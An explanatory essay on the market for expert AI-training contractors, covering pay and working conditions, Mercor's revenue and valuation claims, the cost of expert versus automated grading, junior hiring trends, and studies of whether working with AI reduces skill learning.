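AI developers buy much of their expert feedback from companies that recruit professionals as contractors, such as Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Mercor. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these contractors for The Verge's investigation *You Could Be Next* (2026). Some of them grade chatbot answers, but many produce the material that a machine later uses for grading. They write rubrics, grade other people's rubrics, write ideal answers, or explain each step they took to reach one. Developers often want only "stumpers", the contractors' term for tasks that the developer's model fails.

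Some projects simulate a whole workplace. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers spends several days writing a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks for an invented business, such as a mining company thinking of building data centres. Another team then uses these documents to set tasks that the model can't do, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

### Pay and working conditions

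On 5 December 2026, the median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour, according to the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Professionals can earn much more, and recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The rate also depends heavily on the recruiter, as shown in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares each platform's median.

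| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Some platforms hire mainly in poorer countries, which explains part of the gap. These are also advertised rates, and contractors may get few hours. According to Business Insider, Mercor said in October 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 a day per contractor, or one hour's work at the median rate.

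The work starts and stops because developers buy a batch of data, test its effect on the model, and decide whether they want more. Most of the contractors Dzieza interviewed said pay fell and deadlines tightened as projects went on. Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged videos at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

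These conditions can also make the feedback worse. Mercor's software records what contractors do on their computers, partly to stop them from using AI. One retail expert's time limit for writing each task was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned the software off and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a question they couldn't answer, so some of the work the developer was paying for as human expertise came from a chatbot.

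Contractors have sued Mercor over their employment status and their data. A proposed class action filed in Texas in May 2026 alleges that Mercor misclassifies its workers, and the company wants the case to go to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Mercor also faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*).

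### Mercor's figures

On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Some of that money went to employees who sold their own shares in the round, rather than to the business. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that the company hasn't said how much.

In the announcement *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody writes that the company has "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. Few of them can be earning much, and most have probably only signed up. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to financial documents seen by reporters for The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Even if Mercor kept none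 of that, five million people would get about $123 each for six months.

Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, which means running AI models, as on "employee salaries". Mercor's experts are contractors, and the post doesn't mention their pay, so the ratio doesn't compare inference with the cost of experts. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day for contractors, or at least $730 million a year. Mercor had roughly 200 employees in the United States in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. If they earned $250,000 each on average, their salaries would total $50 million and inference would cost $150 million, about a fifth of what the contractors received. Salaries would have to total about $243 million for inference to cost as much as the contractors. Mercor has grown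 since December 2025, so the true share may be quite different. The ratio is also Foody's own claim, with no accounts to support it.

The revenue figures are more reliable. Foody said in July that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, or about $167 million for that month. The documents imply an average of $102 million a month for the half-year, so the two figures are compatible if revenue was growing quickly. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor says it will now help ordinary businesses test and train AI agents on their own work, but customers other than model builders brought in only about $55 million in the half-year.

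### What 10,000 comparisons cost

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each model's three attempts at each of 220 tasks. This took 1,980 comparisons per model, or 13,860 for the seven models they tested, so 10,000 comparisons is a realistic number for a serious evaluation.

Each comparison took more than an hour. At exactly one hour, 10,000 would take one full-time expert about five years. Contractors usually work part-time, and one listing, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, asks for 10 to 20 hours a week. A hundred experts working 20 hours a week would finish in five weeks. The bill depends on whom the developer hires:

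| Who grades | Rate | Cost of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor at the median advertised rate | $50 an hour | $500,000 |
| Specialist professional | $100 an hour | $1 million |
| Lawyer on the best-paying platform | $141 an hour | $1.4 million |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 an hour | $4 million |
| Automated grader | $3 a comparison | $30,000 |

*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) is the source of the $100 rate and reports that platforms offer specialists that much or more. The human costs exclude the recruiter's margin. Patwardhan and colleagues say their automated grader is faster and cheaper than experts but don't give a price, so the $3 is an assumption based on GPT-6 Astra's average cost of just under $3 for each research calculation in *TheoPhysEval*. If each comparison takes ten minutes and a hundred run at once, the grader finishes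 in about 17 hours.

At these prices, the specialists cost 33 times as much as the automated grader, which agreed with *GDPval*'s experts 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. A million dollars is a small part of a leading developer's budget, so the developer can afford to have experts evaluate a new model, but it could not have them score every attempt in training.

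Rubrics let the same number of expert hours cover more answers. If an expert needs five hours to write a task with its rubric, 10,000 hours produces 2,000 tasks, and an automated grader can then apply each rubric to any number of answers. This helps explain why so many contractors now write grading criteria.

### What the rising spending shows

Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than for the whole of 2025. This growth is consistent with developers continuing to need experts, but also with experts passing on their knowledge once, field by field, after which developers will need them less.

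Suppose the first year of expert data in any field costs $100 million. Developers start on two new fields in the first year, four in the second, six in the third and none in the fourth. The table compares total spending if each field costs $20 million a year to maintain after its first year with total spending if it still costs $100 million a year.

| Year | Upkeep of $20 million | Upkeep of $100 million |
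|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $440 million | $600 million |
| 3 | $720 million | $1,200 million |
| 4 | $240 million | $1,200 million |

Spending rises for three years in both cases. Total spending does not show how much expert help the old fields still need until developers run out of new ones.

Developers may not run out of expert knowledge to buy soon. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that the public benchmarks in its index cover 208 of 923 occupations and about 5% of occupational tasks. Mercor benefits if this gap looks large, and developers' private data may cover much more. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is looking for customers among Chinese model developers. New customers could raise its revenue even if each bought the same knowledge only once.

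Dzieza describes one case in which demand for experts in a field seems to have disappeared. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. By late 2025, the models could answer almost anything he asked, including questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he was still out of work, while recruiters were asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. This is only one man's account, but it is consistent with the idea that experts need to transfer their knowledge to models only once, at least in a field like linguistic theory, which changes more slowly than tax law.

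Total revenue can't separate the two views, but more detailed records could:

- Spending on a single field over several years, counting only work for the same developer. A steep fall after the first year or two would support one-time transfer.
- The hours an expert needs to write a task that the best model fails. If these keep rising, the expert has less left to teach, at least in a form that fits into a task.
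- Purchases after a rule changes. If developers buy new legal data whenever a major statute is amended, but buy little in fields where the rules stay the same, experts are mainly keeping models up to date.
- The quality of a model's work after a developer stops buying expert data in one field. Other experts would compare old and new work without knowing which was which.

### Junior hiring

Al-Dahle fears that automation will remove the junior jobs in which people learn to evaluate. The best-known evidence on those jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% (16% in the November 2025 revision) in the occupations where AI can do the most tasks, relative to those where it can do the fewest. Employment of older workers in the same occupations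 held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, and the pattern remained after technology companies were excluded. It doesn't rule out causes that affect junior staff specifically. Companies had hired many young programmers during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it. Higher interest rates also make it less attractive to fund training that takes years to bring a return. Advertised software jobs in the United States began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

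*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) followed about 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at those that adopted generative AI, compared with those that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from the rest in other ways. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official employment records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations.

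AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, especially software, but nobody has established by how much. General figures on graduate hiring are little help in measuring this, because hiring was weak across the whole economy. For example, Dzieza reports that the job site Handshake found in August 2025 that its postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year and that each one drew 26% more applications.

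If firms hired fewer beginners, the supply of evaluators would take years to shrink. The professionals who worked on *GDPval* needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. If the drop in hiring began in 2023, the shortage would reach people with 14 years' experience around 2037. A 16% fall would also leave most of the supply intact. A hundred lawyers can do 10,000 comparisons in five weeks, and the United States has more than a million lawyers, so developers are unlikely to run out of people to measure their models. A shortage of people to check finished work is more likely, because the amount of checking grows with AI's output.

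### Whether people learn less when they work with AI

The people firms do hire may also learn less if they work with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster, and in a quiz afterwards, without AI, it averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an evaluator needs most.

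Engineers who handed the assistant the whole task tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain concepts or the code it wrote did much better. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment also covered only one short session, and a person who learns little on the first day may catch up with practice.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed as a tutor, or with only a textbook and their notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its students then did 17% worse than the no-AI group in an exam taken without AI. The tutor gave hints instead of answers and had information from teachers about common mistakes. It raised practice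 scores by 127%, and its students did about as well in the exam as the no-AI group, so its design prevented the harm but did not help them learn more.

Experienced professionals may also lose skills. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

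### Training evaluators on purpose

AI can also teach people well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning physics class at Harvard. Each of 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The instructors had built the tutor around their own step-by-step solutions, so it depended on experts who already knew the subject and how to teach it.

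Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and by much more among beginners. During software outages, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions. But a support agent soon finds out whether the problem is solved, whereas a junior lawyer who adopts a model's memo on a trademark licence won't find out that it should have mentioned Article 53.

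For that kind of work, a firm could have juniors write their own memo before seeing the model's, then go through the differences with a senior lawyer. It could also plant errors in finished memos and later tell juniors which ones they missed, giving them feedback that real cases rarely provide. The tutoring experiments make this plausible, but they tested students on physics and mathematics over hours or weeks, while professionals learn to judge work over years.

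Somebody also has to pay to train new experts. A junior who drafts a memo by hand is slower than the model, and may leave for another firm once trained. Evaluation contracts don't replace this training, because they usually go to people who already have the expertise. Their confidentiality terms also make it hard for contractors to prove to a later employer what they have done. A firm that plans to rely on human checking in ten years therefore has a reason to pay for some slower work now, although it would save money in the short run by leaving the training to its competitors.
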